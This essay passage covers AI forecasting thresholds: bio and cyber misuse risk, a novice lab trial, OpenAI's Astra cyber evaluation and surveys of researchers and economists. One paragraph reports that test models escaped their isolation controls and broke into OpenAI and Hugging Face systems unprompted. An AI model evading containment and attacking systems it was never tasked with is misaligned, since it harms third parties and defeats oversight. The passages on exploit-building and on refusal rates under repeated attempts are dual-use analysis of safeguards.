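The policies also differ in what they compare AI with. OpenAI counts the help a novice gets beyond the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. These old baselines show increases in risk that build up in small steps. If five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by 20%, the fifth raises it by about 150% over the baseline. But when Google decides whether to release a model, it also considers what other companies' models already offer. A model that would add a lot of risk on its own may add little if a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

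Whether a threshold refers to novices or experts also determines whom a company must guard against. A novice will probably use the ordinary product, so the company can screen requests and block accounts. But a state might steal the model and remove its safeguards. Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft at its weapons threshold, because the groups that would gain most from the model's help probably couldn't steal it. For new weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt stricter security that can withstand well-resourced attackers.

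### Novices in the laboratory

The best direct test of the low threshold in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial that compared novices with and without language models. It was the largest and longest trial of whether these models help novices carry out complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory.

The models helped people start tasks and get further through the procedures, even where they did not raise the share who finished in time. This result came from exploratory analyses, so the evidence is tentative. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers suggest that watching is a better way to learn some laboratory skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. They also warn that models' strong scores on written biology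 tests may exaggerate how much the models help with laboratory work.

Novices can get further through a procedure without finishing it more often, because one failed step is enough to stop them. If a procedure has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, about 3% of novices will finish. If AI raises the chance to 60% per step, about 8% will. In a trial with 100 people in each group, about 3 would finish without AI and 8 with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, even though AI had more than doubled the success rate. A trial that finds no clear effect on completion therefore can't rule out an effect that matters.

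The trial is still good evidence that a chatbot's knowledge does not turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. It is weaker evidence about AI today, because the models it tested are more than a year old. Newer models may be better at working out why an experiment failed. But if novices mostly lack manual skill, improved written advice will help them less than the models' progress on other tests would suggest.

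Anthropic has kept its safeguards for the low threshold, including programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. When one success could cause catastrophic damage, a company can reasonably take precautions before a trial shows that novices succeed more often.

### Astra crosses the high cyber threshold

AI has gone further in cyberattacks than in biological misuse because cyberattacks need no laboratory. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1, 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

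OpenAI's evidence included Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A model may have seen old flaws discussed in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. During the test, it also found and used two "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about. In separate expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and built working attacks on both.

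These results are strong evidence that Astra can do what OpenAI's threshold describes. They don't show how far it surpasses people, because OpenAI did not publish scores for security professionals on the same tasks, and the experts who led the assessments were not competing with the model. Human researchers also find zero-days, and a good team with enough time might have found the same ones. Astra's ability to look for them across many systems without a person guiding each step is the larger change. The results come from a version with special access for security work, which ordinary users don't get.

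Weaker models had already done damage. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, so none of these models had a Critical rating.

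That incident was a failure of control rather than misuse, and an ordinary customer wouldn't have had models with reduced safeguards. But it does show that AI below the Critical threshold could compromise a real company, so a forecaster who expected serious cyber incidents only after models reached that threshold would have expected them too late.

### Many weak attackers or one strong one

A simple formula puts both thresholds on the same scale. If *N* attackers each have a probability *p* of success, and a success causes damage *D*, the expected harm is

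*N* × *p* × *D*.

Suppose 1,000 unskilled attackers each have a 0.1% chance of causing $100 million of damage, and one skilled group has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million from the unskilled attackers combined and the same from the skilled group. The table shows how AI could change these amounts. All the figures are invented.

| Attackers | Number | Chance of success | Damage | Expected harm |
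| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unskilled, without AI | 1,000 | 0.1% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Skilled group, without AI | 1 | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Unskilled, and AI triples their chance | 1,000 | 0.3% | $100 million | $300 million |
| The same, and twice as many people try | 2,000 | 0.3% | $100 million | $600 million |
| Skilled group, and AI makes its attack ten times as damaging | 1 | 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
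| Unskilled, and AI gives them the skilled group's original abilities | 1,000 | 10% | $1 billion | $100 billion |

The last row is by far the worst outcome, and it is more plausible for cyberattacks than for biology. If a model can plan and carry out an attack from a general goal, its user needs almost no skill. A model that crosses the high cyber threshold could therefore also help novices more than any tutor could, unless its developer restricts access. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work, so the two thresholds are further apart.

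There are also far fewer attackers than users. Many people have a motive for cyberattacks, which can make money through ransoms, for example. Very few people want to start a pandemic, which might kill them too. The low threshold still matters in biology because the damage could be so large. If 1,000 people would try, and AI gave each an extra one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would rise by $10 billion. No laboratory trial could detect such a small change, so much of the disagreement about novices rests on guesses about how many people would try and how much AI would raise their chances.

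Groups with the same expected harm can also pose different risks. If the 1,000 unskilled attackers in the first row act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, compared with 10% for the skilled group. But each of their successes does a tenth as much damage as a success by the skilled group, and defenders can learn from the first one. The attackers also may not be independent if they all use the same AI. A mistake in its advice could make them all fail, and a published way around its safeguards could help them all at once.

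Forecasts of misuse therefore depend on safeguards as well as capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Even a high refusal rate protects much less against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried five times would get at least one answer 36% of the time from Astra and 93% of the time from Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, though, repeated ones make an account easier to spot, and one answer is a long way from a successful attack.

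### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI may give defenders a temporary advantage. One fix can protect everyone who uses a program, whereas attackers still have to break into individual targets. OpenAI began reporting Astra's two zero-days to the software's maintainers so they could fix them.

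Google relies partly on this argument. It accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but expects automated defence and other adaptation to make very strict security unnecessary. For weapons, it argues instead that defences against some of the threats are difficult to build. A software company can release a fix overnight, but a vaccine has to go through development, manufacture and distribution, even if AI designs it quickly.

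The advantage in cybersecurity depends on people installing the repairs. Defence resembles Kremer's O-ring production, because one weak part can ruin the whole. If a hospital runs 20 programs and each has a 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Cutting the chance per program to 1% lowers the total to 18%. AI could make that improvement cheap, but OpenAI lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have lasted for decades. An attacker can start using a new model at once, while the hospital may need months to replace an old system that its scanners depend on.

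Restricting the strongest models gives defenders time but also takes tools away from them. OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. A large bank may get special access, while a small hospital has to wait for its software suppliers to find the flaws.

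## Surveys of AI researchers and economists

People who use different thresholds usually disagree about many other things, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold itself changes their forecasts. Survey organizers can help isolate its effect by putting differently worded questions to similar people, or by asking everyone to assume the same level of AI and predict what would follow.

### Every task or every occupation

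AI Impacts has run the longest series of such surveys among AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues gave forecasts. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about tasks and 774 answered one about occupations.

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
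- Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and concerned what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. Under either definition, a machine that outperformed every expert but cost more than hiring one wouldn't count. Neither definition specifies whether machines must beat typical workers or the best ones, so researchers had to decide that themselves.

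In three rounds of the survey, researchers predicted that full automation would become feasible many decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet it should be feasible no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of full automation by | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
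| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about full automation, researchers had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date. The organizers could test this by putting the same questions about occupations before the HLMI question.

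Dates also depended on how the survey asked for them, even though the threshold was the same. Some researchers named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, and their answers put it 34 years away.

Combining the answers into one date takes further judgement, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then decide how to combine the curves. Suppose 60% of researchers give an 80% chance of HLMI by 2050 and the rest give a 5% chance. The average is 50%, although no researcher gave that answer.

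These dates are now mostly of historical interest. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, summed up the researchers' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI has improved a great deal since then. In 2023, researchers gave only six of 39 tasks less than an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and one of the six was solving a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, mathematicians and AI companies had used AI to solve two Millennium Prize problems.

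### Other definitions of human-level AI

Forecasters have used the name HLMI for very different thresholds. The 2023 survey defined it as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mistakenly describes that survey's HLMI as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This much easier threshold comes from a survey that Müller and Bostrom published in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). A reader who confuses the two will think that the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to match typical workers only in 2047.

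| Survey | Threshold | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, people forecasting AI progress in 2025 | Every cognitive task, better than humans | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts, spring 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a professional at the 90th percentile | 2050 |

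The third row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Higher thresholds don't always have later dates in this table, because the surveys also differ in when they took place and who answered. People who enter an AI forecasting exercise may expect faster progress than other experts do.

The last row has the most careful definition, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It specifies the comparison group, the range of tasks and the AI's maximum cost, which is five times that of the human labour it replaces. But few employers would pay five times a worker's wage for somewhat better work, so AI could meet this definition and still displace hardly anyone. A footnote describes the threshold as "top human performance", a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

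The 2050 date is also conditional on such AI arriving this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

### The economists' three scenarios

Knowing exactly when human-level AI will arrive would not be enough to predict its effect on the economy. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

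*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) covers economic effects in much more detail. The study, for the Forecasting Research Institute, ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and surveyed five groups: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Each participant gave an overall forecast and then separate forecasts for three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

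| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Review scientific literature like a capable doctoral student; do half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerks; write a prize-winning book; run robots in any home or factory | 14.0% |

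An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios don't specify how widely people use AI. Karger and colleagues reminded participants that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay adoption.

The 14% is participants' estimate of the chance that a panel of experts would choose the rapid scenario as the best overall match, not the chance that everything in it comes true. Uneven progress is therefore hard to classify. If AI surpassed every programmer and paralegal while robots still struggled to clear a table, the panel might choose either the moderate or the rapid scenario, even though offices would have changed far more than factories.

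The next table gives median forecasts for annual US growth in 2045–2049 and for labour force participation in 2050. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and was 62.6% in early 2025. The table combines the two groups of AI experts.

| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth, rapid scenario | Participation, overall forecast | Participation, rapid scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
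| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Growth forecasts for the moderate scenario fell between the overall forecasts and those for the rapid scenario. In the slow scenario, economists expected US labour force participation to be 59.2% in 2050. The difference between the slow and rapid scenarios suggests that AI would remove roughly 10 million people from the US labour force. This figure excludes people who lose a job and keep looking for another, and people who take a pay cut.

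The forecasts are also much less certain than the medians alone suggest. For growth in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7%, and some AI experts expected well over 10%. The sample is another reason for caution, because only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey. The economists who finished it were younger and more often European than those invited, though weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference.

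### Why economists expect modest growth

Growth of 3.5% would still be fast for the United States. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the last decade in which US growth averaged more than that was 1992–2001. At that rate, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast. The 3.5% forecast is surprising only because the scenario assumes that AI surpasses people at most tasks.

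Economists most often cited the adoption lag as a reason AI might not raise growth much or quickly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Power plants, data centres and robot factories also take years to build. Economists expected an ageing population, trade wars, climate change and falling immigration to offset some of the gains. Some thought very capable AI could itself reduce output, through unrest, war or large numbers of people leaving work. Several noted that no developed economy has ever sustained growth of 10% or more.

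The adoption lag is a good reason to expect little growth by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when companies would have had more than 15 years to adopt AI that in 2030 was already as cheap and reliable as people. Yet the economists' median growth forecast for the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% in the late 2020s to 3.5% in the late 2040s. This may be because they expect a series of one-off gains, each of which raises output and then stops adding to growth.

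The forecast is cautious by the growth model that Barak uses. In that model, output rises 25% if AI takes over a fifth of the work and does it instantly, or if it does two-fifths of the work twice as productively. But in the rapid scenario, AI can do more than half of all tasks better than people. The comparison is rough, because the economists' overall forecast already includes some benefit from AI, but it implies that people would keep doing a lot of work that AI could do better.

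The price condition is a partial defence of the economists. AI that only just matched human costs would be so-so automation on a large scale. But the price would have to stay near the human level for 20 years, which is unlikely if AI keeps getting cheaper as fast as Barak estimates. Robots, however, may get cheaper much more slowly than software.

The economists' forecasts for occupations are also hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses all paralegals and clerical workers. The economists expected office and professional jobs to keep their present share of the labour force, about 20%, until 2050, while superforecasters expected it to fall to 16%. The economists' predictions of which occupations would grow by 2030 were unrelated to the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

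Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has given a higher estimate for much weaker AI. 赵 reports in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* that McCrory used the time Claude's users save to calculate that current models, used as they are now, could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year. The rapid scenario in Karger and colleagues' study adds only one point to the economists' growth forecast. Anthropic sells AI, and time saved on a task doesn't always become extra output, as the study of GitHub developers showed. McCrory also expects companies to go through an expensive reorganization before they benefit.

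### Have forecasters underestimated AI before?

Past forecasts suggest that experts have often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests. Experts it surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

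In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

This record is a good reason to doubt the 14% chance that economists gave the rapid scenario, especially now that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. It is much weaker evidence against the economists' 3.5% growth forecast, which assumes the rapid scenario happens, because people can underestimate AI and still be right that the economy responds slowly. In the AI Futures Project's survey for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. This slightly suggests that forecasters underestimate economic effects too, though AI revenue is still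 a small part of the economy.

Short-term accuracy also hasn't shown whose long-term view is better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as those who expected it later.

### Capability or its effects?

Karger and colleagues also measured the sources of experts' disagreement about the economy in 2050. Experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Their forecasts differed even when they assumed the same scenario for AI capabilities.

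A later Anthropic survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It compared US adults with Anthropic's own staff. Only one in 20 US workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, while most of the staff thought so about theirs. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

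The results are compatible because one study compares experts with each other, while the other compares the public with people who build AI. The studies also cover different outcomes. People can fairly easily agree that AI will eliminate some jobs as it does more work, but agreeing on a growth rate for the late 2040s is much harder.

The Anthropic survey also shows how much growth forecasts depend on whether people estimate growth themselves or a model calculates it. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers entered people's answers about AI into an economic model, which gave median US growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Karger and colleagues asked people for growth rates directly, and even in the rapid scenario no group's median for 2030 was above 3.7%. People who estimate growth themselves can allow for power shortages,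 lawsuits and cautious managers, which a model leaves out unless its builders include them.

### Could AI reorganize companies itself?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026 to announce a research organization called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that advanced AI could transform society. But they expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly AI improves. They contrast this with the "technological determinism" they attribute to many AI executives, the view that superintelligence will sweep away human and organizational obstacles.

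AT&T's slow conversion of its exchanges and the software company's gradual climb to twice as many pull requests support them. But in both cases, people did the reorganizing. In the rapid scenario, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive, so it could plan the changes, rewrite the software and train the staff. McCrory also expects AI agents to make it much cheaper for companies to find partners and agree on contracts, which could change what work a company does itself.

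How much time this would save depends on the cause of the delay. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to adopt a diagnostic system: six to connect records, redesign procedures and train staff, and four for clinical trials, regulators and insurers. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the total falls to 4.6 years. If it does that part a hundred times as fast, the total only falls to just over four years. Better AI might design shorter trials, but patients would still take time to recover or relapse, and regulators and insurers would still have to agree.

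Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI could take over the organizing completely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they argue that artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Even if they are right, a new company could avoid much of the delay by building its procedures around AI from the start. Kapoor and colleagues' position is therefore most convincing for hospitals, schools and governments, which outsiders can't easily replace, and less so for software and online services, where a faster competitor can take the customers.

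### A better forecast question

Most of the survey questions above cover what AI could do but not how widely people will use it. "When will AI match human translators?" has the same problem, and it doesn't specify the translators, the texts or the price. A better version would ask for two dates, one for when AI could match the translators and one for when people will widely use it to translate.

A survey could include two questions about the user manuals that US manufacturers publish in Spanish. First, in what year will bilingual readers, without knowing which version is which, rate AI's translation at least as good as the median paid technical translator's in at least half of comparisons? The AI translation, including checking and correction, must cost no more than a quarter of what that translator charged in 2026. Second, in what year will manufacturers publish at least half of their new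 Spanish manuals without a person correcting the translation?

The first condition specifies the group, task, quality and price, and the second adds the level of use. They need separate dates because either could be met first. If manufacturers accept translations worse than the median translator's, the second condition will be met earlier. If a mistranslated safety warning could lead to a lawsuit, manufacturers may keep human reviewers for years after AI has met the first condition.

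Replacing "the median paid technical translator" with "the best five technical translators" would turn the first part into a top-human question and leave the second unchanged. If that change moved the first date by ten years, it would show that the choice of threshold matters for this task. A forecast about jobs would also need a third part, on how many hours of human translation manufacturers pay for, because cheaper translation might lead them to publish manuals in more languages.
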